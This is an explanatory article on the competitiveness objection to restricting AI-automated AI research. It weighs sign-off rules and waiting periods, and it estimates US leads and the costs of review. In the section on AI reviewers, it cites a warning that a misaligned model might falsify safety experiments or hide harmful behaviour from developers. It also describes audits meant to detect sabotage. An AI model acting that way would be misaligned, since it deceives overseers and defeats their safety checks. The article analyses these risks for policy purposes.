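# The competitiveness objection to restricting automated AI research

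## What would be restricted, and what is the competitiveness objection?

The competitiveness objection is an argument against rules that would limit the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. People who raise it argue that such rules slow only the developers who obey them, so less careful companies or states take the lead in AI. The argument became a practical political issue in 2026, when leading companies reported that their own models were doing much of the work of AI development, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, asked the US Congress to limit the speed of this process by law.

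The dispute is mostly about frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train models at or near the highest current capability. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's current capability, so people usually give it in months.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

In automated AI research, AI systems do some or all of the research and engineering on other AI systems. Successor training is the narrower task of designing and training a more capable model to replace the current one. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each model builds a more capable successor. Amodei and others call the loop "full" recursive self-improvement when no human takes part.

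A company can automate much of its research and still be far from full automation. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for partial automation. Under this test, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) automate most of a company's internal research and engineering once the company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

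Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own work. It reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that its team had used early versions of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to improve the training of later versions, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* in February 2026. Nine months later METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

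People still chose the research directions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

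Anthropic also tested research judgement, using moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. Its best model of April 2026 proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64% of them. On a separate set, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, and another copy of Claude judged the results, so the figures are better evidence of how the models' judgement is changing than of how good it is. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be "capable of it in the near future".

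### Three ways to restrict it

The most sweeping rule would ban training successor AI systems without human involvement. In 2024, a group of scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, proposed a version of this rule as a red line, saying that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Under such a ban, a company could still hand most of the work to its models, as long as people approved and took part.

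How strict the ban is therefore depends on what counts as approval. If an engineer can approve a finished plan with a click, the ban puts almost no burden on developers and protects almost nobody. If the person who approves has to understand how the new model learned what it learned, the burden might be heavy. Clymer and colleagues observed that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. Their own recommendation, which came out of a workshop of 20 experts, leaned towards the stricter reading. They wanted developers to understand thoroughly the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even as agents take over the work. They also advised against relying on AI systems to assess the safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust those systems, so developers could not simply let a model do the approving.

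Under a human sign-off rule, a responsible person must approve a named step in building a model before it goes ahead. The step might be the start of a large training run, the first use of a new model inside the company, or its public release. The checkpoint system that Amodei floated in a September 2026 essay is similar. As NDTV Profit described it, a model that reached a defined level of capability could not advance or go into use until there was evidence that it had specific safety properties. Such a checkpoint depends on evidence about the model rather than on a person's judgement, though in practice someone would have to judge the evidence. Amodei also considered direct limits on the use of AI to improve AI, but thought that developers might find them easier to circumvent than tests of a model's behaviour.

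In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period, a fixed time after a new frontier model is trained during which its developer may not use it to improve later models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside examiners with access like an employee's), speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The waiting period is his suggested way to impose the speed limit. The Straits Times reported that he recommended 60 to 90 days. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a mocking account of the essay, adds that a qualified agency could extend the period, and that Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

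Anthropic itself adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at developing future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety work is exempt, and research can continue with older models. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the period, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on the next generation.

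The 14-day wait applies to every frontier model that Anthropic trains from now on. On the same day, the company separately announced a one-time delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

Unlike the other two rules, a waiting period requires no one's approval. It ends on schedule whether or not people have used the time to study the model. The delay is therefore easier to predict than the delay from sign-off, which matters for the objection, but a careless developer could also comply without learning anything.

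### The argument in five premises

The objection is stronger in some hands than in others, and people often state only part of it. In full it has five premises:

1. The rule slows the developers who obey it.
2. Their rivals will not obey it.
3. The delay is large enough to shift the lead.
4. The new leader is less careful than the old one, or more dangerous for some other reason.
5. Nothing feasible would bind the rivals to the same rule.

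The conclusion is that the rule leaves people less safe than they would be without it. The argument needs every premise, because a rule that doesn't set back the developers who follow it can't cause them to lose the lead, and even one that sets them back a lot does no harm of this kind if the developer who overtakes them is just as careful.

The delay in premise 1 differs from the shift in premise 3. The competitive penalty is the part of its lead that a developer loses because it obeys a rule its rivals do not. A one-month penalty hardly matters to a developer that is a year ahead, but it puts a developer with a two-week lead behind its rival. Judging the competitive effect of a delay therefore requires an estimate of the lead as well. Amodei, who favours the rule, called even his company's six-week postponement "very substantial" by the standards of the race.

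Premise 2 is a prediction about what rivals would choose to do if left alone, whereas premise 5 is a claim about what laws, treaties, export controls or commercial pressure could make them do. Premise 5 is much harder to establish because it rules out a whole range of measures at once. It also covers evasion, such as a company moving restricted work to a place with looser rules (regulatory arbitrage) or a government taking that work into a secret programme.

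Premise 5 also distinguishes unilateral from conditional restraint. A developer practises unilateral restraint if it holds back whatever others do, and the objection applies fully to this. Conditional restraint means holding back only if others verifiably do the same, so the objection applies only where that condition fails or a rival cheats. Anthropic took the conditional position on a general slowdown in June 2026, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that it could verify. Conditional restraint therefore depends heavily on verification, the means of establishing that another party is keeping an agreement. Anthropic thought verification would be harder here than in earlier arms control, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

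A national law falls between unilateral and shared restraint. If Congress passed Amodei's waiting period, it would bind every American frontier developer, so the companies would share the restraint, but the United States would still be acting unilaterally.

### Rival states and rival companies

Most politicians who use the argument have China in mind. On 26 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said those who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) carried the remarks from Al Jazeera. He had earlier said "Whoever wins AI, wins", as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported.

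Trump's claim that America is "leading by a lot" counts against premise 3, because a given delay endangers a large lead less than a small one. But a large lead also gives America more to lose. His position makes more sense if he thinks the lead is large but easy to squander, or that a first restriction would soon lead to others.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated premise 2 briefly, saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. At a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026, he also argued for premise 4, saying that if China were to pull away, "then nothing else would matter", including the American defence budget. *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, linked his remarks to worry in Washington about Chinese open-weight models,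 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Two months later, he described a new US–China dialogue on testing advanced models and on serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, so he accepted talks about the risks without changing his position on the pace of development.

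The same argument can be made about a rival company instead of China. "I'm not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down," said one person quoted by Scientific American on Anthropic's June proposal. One reaction that Freedom Bunker collected after Amodei's November essay made the same point about Google, which had released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October.

The strength of the objection depends on whether the rival is a company or a state. Premise 5 looks weak against an American company, because Congress has the power to bind Musk's company and Google as well as Anthropic, however likely it is to do so. Premise 5 is much more plausible against China, and the danger in premise 4 is also different. People mostly fear that a rival company will be careless, but they also fear that a rival state will be careful and use the technology for its own ends. A speaker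 who switches between the two kinds of rival can make all five premises sound true when no single rival satisfies them all.

Anthropic's statement of the objection covers both. A slowdown that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", it wrote, "could leave everyone less safe". This version deserves the most serious consideration because it rests on safety alone, not on a national or commercial interest in winning. It also comes from a company that would like to see a slowdown if one could be made to work. Amodei accepts part of the argument too. In his November essay he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore disagrees with Trump and Bessent about the size of the delay and what can bind rivals, but hardly at all about the danger of losing.

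Critics often conflate the competitiveness objection with a charge of regulatory capture, in which established firms use rules to keep out newcomers. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, made that charge against Amodei in September 2026. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made it in November, arguing that rules aimed at the few laboratories that can afford large legal teams would let those laboratories write the rules and shut out others. Regulatory capture would help the leading companies, while the competitiveness objection is that a rule would hurt them. Both can be true only if the firms that suffer are domestic newcomers and the rivals that gain are beyond the reach of the law.

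### Losing the lead and waiting for people

Another version of the objection concerns human review itself rather than who ends up ahead. AI systems work faster every year and people do not, so a rule that keeps a person in the loop would hold the whole process to that person's speed. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from the single-digit thousands to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, almost all of them AI systems. No plausible number of human approvers could read what such a workforce produces.

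This version does not depend on rivals. If every developer in the world obeyed a sign-off rule, nobody would lose the lead, but new medicines and other benefits of faster progress might still arrive later. If rivals do not obey, the two versions compound, because the penalty for obeying grows each time the machines get faster. A waiting period takes up no reviewer's time, so only the worry about the lead applies to it. Both versions apply to sign-off. The second also applies to a ban on training without human involvement, and it applies more strongly the more the ban demands of human approval.

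Some of this delay would exist without any rule. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had already become a bottleneck inside the company, although no law required sign-off at the time. A sign-off rule adds only the review that a developer would otherwise have skipped.

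## Would human approval become the bottleneck in AI research?

The first premise of the objection, that approval slows the developers who obey the rule, rests on some arithmetic from computer engineering. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. If *a* is the share of the original work that gets faster, and *s* is the factor by which it gets faster, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole:

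speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and people spend 5 of them on review and approval. AI systems take over the other 95 hours of work and do it 50 times faster, in 1.9 hours. Review still takes 5 hours, so the project now takes 6.9 hours. That is about 14.5 times faster, and review has grown from 5% of the total time to about 72%. Even if the other work took no time, the project would be only 20 times faster.

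The loss from human review is small while AI gives only a modest boost, but it grows as AI gets faster, so the objection is stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2026. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled applied to "well specified tasks", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WPXI. If the whole research process ran twice as fast and still included the 5 hours of review, removing the review would raise the speed from 2 times to about 2.2. If AI did the other work 10 times faster, the same 5 hours would limit the overall speedup to 6.9 times, and if AI did it 500 times faster, to about 19.

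The formula assumes that review time grows in proportion to the work, and that everything else stops while people review. A developer can often lose less time than the formula predicts by continuing other projects while one waits for approval. Delays can also be longer than predicted, because a reviewer who needs ten minutes to read a proposal may not open it until the next morning.

### What happened to code review

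Code review is the best-documented case of people approving work that AI systems produce. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments on it and approves it before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

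The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of the tools from company-wide trends, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate was that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

Reviewers could not keep up as pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, which left each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

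Among changes that still received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from first commit to merge at the worst point and at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. He and his colleagues concluded that the company had kept pace by having work bypass human reviewers, since the reviewers had not become any faster.

No law stopped the company from doing that. If a sign-off rule had covered every code change, the slow queue would have set the pace for everything. This is the most direct evidence for the objection. But the company's merged code did not get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledged that these measures miss many defects. The data also come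 from one company, which was unusually well placed to benefit from AI and was not a frontier developer.

Reviewers in public AI projects have also been writing fewer comments per line of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Among changes with no detectable AI use, the share that received a formal human review stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for those changes and to 36% for changes that showed traces of AI use. The method cannot detect all AI use, so the gap between 46% and 36% probably means little.

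Most of the public evidence about frontier developers comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. The company cited Amdahl's law to explain the bottleneck in its code review, but did not report how long changes wait for a reviewer. Staff also had far more ideas and projects than they could pursue, so review was not the only human limit.

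### Help with research tasks

People still do much more than approve the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers six months of researchers' use of coding agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, whereas before June the agents had run for less total time than people worked.

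An intervention is a correction or a piece of help, which is different from permission to go ahead. The figure matters because an approval rule adds less delay when someone is already watching. A researcher who has to steer an agent twice during a task already knows most of what they need to sign off the result. Approval will add more delay as agents need less help. Anthropic found that the rate at which its staff corrected or took over from Claude had fallen steadily for a year, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Both companies used AI models to classify the outcomes, so the trends are more reliable than the exact percentages.

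### How much each approval point would cost

A sign-off rule could apply to every code change, every experiment, every large training run, or only the decision to train a successor, and the burden would differ enormously between these options. A developer with 1,000 technical staff who each work 160 hours a month would merge about 44,000 pull requests a month at the rate that He and colleagues measured in April 2026. The other quantities in the table, including all the review times, are illustrative assumptions.

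| What a person must approve | Number of decisions | Time for each | Share of staff time | Overall speed-up if all other work runs 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every code change | 44,000 a month | 15 minutes | 6.9% | about 11 times |
| Every experiment | 20,000 a month | 10 minutes | 2.1% | about 25 times |
| Every large training run | 1 a month | 5 people for a week | 0.1% | about 47 times |
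| The choice to train a successor | 2 a year | 10 people for two weeks | 0.1% | about 48 times |

The first two kinds of decision multiply as AI systems do more work. If the agents produced ten times as many code changes, reviewing them all would take about 690 of the 1,000 staff. Large training runs don't multiply in the same way because scarce chips limit how many a developer can start, regardless of how many agents it has.

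Requiring approval for every experiment would be a worse bottleneck than the table suggests, because an experiment is often one step in a fast loop. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run faster. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In April 2026 its best model averaged about a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. If each repetition took ten minutes and the model then had to wait an hour for approval, the loop would take seven times as long, even if the reviewer spent only seconds on each decision. A rule could avoid most of this delay by letting a person approve a whole series of experiments, with limits on computing power and purpose.

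Almost all the burden of requiring human approval for large training runs is delay. If a developer trained two successor models in a year and could do nothing else during a two-week review before each, it would lose four weeks. But reviewers could start while engineers were still preparing the data and chips, and then much of the review would add no delay.

Developers already make such decisions. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January, Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then, according to WPXI. A legal requirement would therefore add little delay at a company that already reviews its large runs carefully.

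### Other things that limit the pace

Amdahl's law applies to every part of the work that AI doesn't speed up, and review may not be the largest such part. Experiments and training runs take time on chips, however quickly an agent writes the code for them. Suppose the 100-hour project includes 25 hours of waiting for chips as well as the 5 hours of review, and AI does the other 70 hours of work 50 times faster. The project then takes 31.4 hours, which is about 3.2 times faster. If AI sped up the review by the same factor too, the project would run about 3.8 times faster. Human review would reduce the project's speed by about 16%, compared with 71% in the example without the wait for chips.

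OpenAI said computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic went further, expecting that if AI systems ever built their successors on their own, the pace of progress would depend entirely on computing power or on how quickly ways were found to use it more efficiently. Human approval would then be one of the few remaining sources of delay that people could choose to keep or remove.

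It isn't clear which limit matters most now. A 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, found limited evidence that partial automation was speeding up general AI capabilities. Anthropic's own tests suggested a new, faster trend, but as of August 2026 independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. IFP added that a shortage of data might limit progress, or that gains in easily checked fields such as mathematics might not carry over to messier work. METR's newer estimate, from November, points towards acceleration, at least at Anthropic and on well-specified tasks. None of these findings shows how much faster research would go without human review.

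If chips are the scarce resource, a developer waiting for approval for one project can use its chips on another. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, chip use for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Use for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

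The company took this to mean that some training and experiments had moved to other models. Such a shift would reduce the loss to a developer awaiting approval, although busy chips don't prove that the substitute work was equally valuable. A rule covering one model may also push capability research onto another model instead of into safety work. IFP proposed encouraging developers to move resources from the riskiest activities into safety research, resilience and wider use of existing AI. It argued that research under such a policy could still advance much faster than it does today.

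### Letting AI do the reviewing

AI could also review AI's work, and developers already rely on it heavily for this. Anthropic uses a Claude reviewer to check proposed code changes before they merge. In a test on past work, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public chat service. This was a real gain, because the company's engineers had missed those bugs. But the test covered known failures in ordinary software, and a reviewer that misses two thirds of them is, by itself, a weak basis for approving a successor model.

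Developers report similar benefits. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads, who said that AI helped them review faster and better. They used it to draft comments, understand changes and decide which ones deserved attention. They also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews as the volume grew. Some organisations have gone further, such as the software company StrongDM, which instructs its coding agents that people must not review the code at all.

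An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote a change if they are the same model or share most of their training. Clymer and colleagues warned that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also falsify safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour when a developer used it to judge other systems. Approval would then be fast because the reviewer had failed to do its job.

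This argument is much stronger against AI approval than against AI assistance. A model that points a reviewer to the twenty riskiest changes saves time and leaves the decision with a person, though its selection also determines what that person doesn't see. Random samples drawn by people would help catch what the model left out. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI as an aid, but not as a replacement for human understanding until someone shows that AI review is adequate.

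### Approval with and without understanding

The silent approvals at the software company that He and colleagues studied show how easily people under pressure start approving work without examining it. The competitiveness objection is strongest against careful review, the kind of approval most worth having. Supporters of a sign-off rule can't answer the objection by saying that a signature takes little time and then claim the safety benefits of careful review.

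Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to understand safety-critical details, including training, testing and the design of safeguards. Beyond keeping records, staff should inspect training data and check experimental code for signs of sabotage, using methods that work even if the AI systems try to subvert them. They should also be able to detect unauthorised training runs. This standard is demanding, but it covers only the parts of development that bear on safety, and a developer could meet it without having a person read every line of code.

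Existing practice often falls short of it. Anthropic counts Claude as leading work when it completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues pointed out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work. They also quoted Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said that he barely looked at raw code any more. If the people who approve a new model haven't understood the thousands of changes that went into it, their infrequent decisions impose little burden but are poorly informed. The low burden in the last two rows of the table therefore depends partly on understanding that staff have to acquire earlier.

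Bodkin and colleagues proposed checking for that understanding without reviewing everything. Independent auditors would choose a sample of contributions, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of about 90 minutes, those people would explain, without using AI, what the work did, why they had designed it that way and how it could fail. They would need a deep understanding of the design, the code and the process, but wouldn't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody can yet do that reliably. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on their work until they had fixed the problem.

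Auditing a random sample of contributions would keep the number of meetings low. If people fail to understand 25% of contributions, 17 audits a quarter would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 miss is 0.75 to the power of 17, or less than 1%. The meetings would last about 26 hours in total, although preparation would take much longer and several people would attend each one.

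Auditing a sample is far more likely to reveal a widespread loss of understanding than a single dangerous change. If only 5% of contributions failed, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same 99% chance of finding a failure, and they would probably miss a single act of sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues recognised that nobody had yet tried the method and that competition might lead companies to weaken it, so they thought an external mandate would be the strongest safeguard. The delay would also depend on how well a developer's staff understood their work. If they had kept up with it, the company would lose some hours to meetings, but if they had lost track of it, the company would have to hold back releases until they caught up.

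## How much of its lead would a restricted developer lose?

The objection's third premise is that the delay is large enough to shift the lead. Testing it requires estimates of the lead and the delay.

### How far ahead the leaders are

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, but only about 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. It would therefore threaten Anthropic's position against OpenAI or Google much more than it would threaten America's position against China.

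Other estimates of the gap with China are close to Amodei's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts the American lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. It says the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened export controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models (training models on the outputs of stronger ones).

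The estimates differ partly because people compare different models. Most outsiders can compare only released models, but frontier developers also have stronger unreleased ones. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Comparing released models can understate the lead of a developer that holds back its best work. Comparing open-weight models can overstate China's lag because, according to Anthropic, Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models private.

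The measured lead also depends on the choice of test. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compared two indices that each combine many test scores into one number, Anthropic's own and Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while Epoch's depends more on progress in advanced mathematics. A single model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026, could also suddenly widen the gap on hacking tasks without changing the general gap much.

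America's advantage in computing power is much larger than its advantage in models. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he reckoned amounted to a lead of one to two years. Anthropic cited a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributed the smaller gap in models to Chinese talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation.

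### How much AI speeds up its own development

How much of its lead a developer would lose under a rule also depends on how much faster it works with the AI that the rule would take away. The most thorough outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

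The estimated speed-up depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analyses of the data gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. But some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, so the estimate could also be too low.

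Anthropic's own figures were slightly lower than METR's. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's research sped up by that much in a few weeks.

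METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI makes Anthropic's progress roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Researchers already had some help from AI in the period used for comparison, so the full effect may be larger.

Anthropic's staff reported much bigger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's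 output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, a company's progress would rise by less than its researchers' output whenever experiments have to wait for chips.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

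### What a waiting period costs

If AI makes research 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, a developer that gave up all AI help would lose between four and a half and five months of progress a year. A waiting period costs far less because the developer can keep using its previous model. Suppose that model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would make it 2.0 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the developer completes 60 × 1.7 = 102 days' worth of unaided work, when it could have completed 60 × 2.0 = 120. It comes out of the wait 18 days of unaided work behind. With the new model, it can do that much in nine days. In general:

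lead lost = length of wait × (1 − old speed-up / new speed-up)

People get 60 days to study the new model, and the developer loses nine days of its lead. The loss rises with the size of the jump from one model to the next, as these examples for a single new model show:

| Speed-up with the old model | Speed-up with the new model | Lead lost in a 14-day wait | Lead lost in a 60-day wait | Lead lost in a 90-day wait |
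|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2 days | 9 days | 14 days |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 4 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2 times | 10 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If the new model could do research that the old one couldn't do at all, the loss would approach the full length of the wait. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this, and it thought progress could accelerate further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also found that Anthropic's models of mid-July might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Larger jumps are therefore a realistic possibility, and a waiting period that sets a developer back by days in 2026 could set it back by weeks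 later.

The loss also rises if jumps of the same size come more often. A developer that made three jumps a year, each as large as the one from 1.7 to 2.0, would lose about 27 days a year to 60-day waits. If two models split that jump equally, the developer would still lose about nine days in total, so more frequent models don't add to the loss when each brings a proportionally smaller improvement. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training only weeks apart, so 60-day waits would have overlapped and left the company working with a model one or two generations old. The loss would still have depended mainly on how much better the newest model was at research.

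This calculation leaves out that slower research also delays the next model, and with it the next increase in speed. Gould and Bostock (2026) included this effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* by using a simulation from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The simulation estimates how quickly AI would reach superintelligence, or abilities far beyond those of the best human experts, as AI takes over research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait after each frontier model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37.

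If Chinese developers kept up their full speed, losing 126 days would use up about a third of a 12-month American lead and more than two-thirds of a six-month one. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would reduce the lead by 10% to 20%. These losses are much larger than the nine days in the first example, probably because they add up over several generations and because AI contributes far more to research near the end of the simulation. If AI's contribution levelled off instead, the losses would be smaller.

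Gould and Bostock meant their result as a criticism of the waiting period, which they thought was too weak. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, and four months is well short of that. Lifland wanted much more delay, arguing in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A rule strict enough to satisfy him would therefore easily meet premise 3 if the United States adopted it alone.

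### Why testing rules are a poor guide to the cost

Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten is much lower, but it is for a different kind of rule. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which required large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties and tell the government if so. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that a large company would need $25 million for the same work. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost.

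People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that the real cost would be about ten times higher, because of complexity, staff time and delay. He therefore settled on 1% of training costs, and allowed perhaps another 1% for later rules such as outside audits and location checks on chips. A 2% rise in cost would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and equal multiples of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

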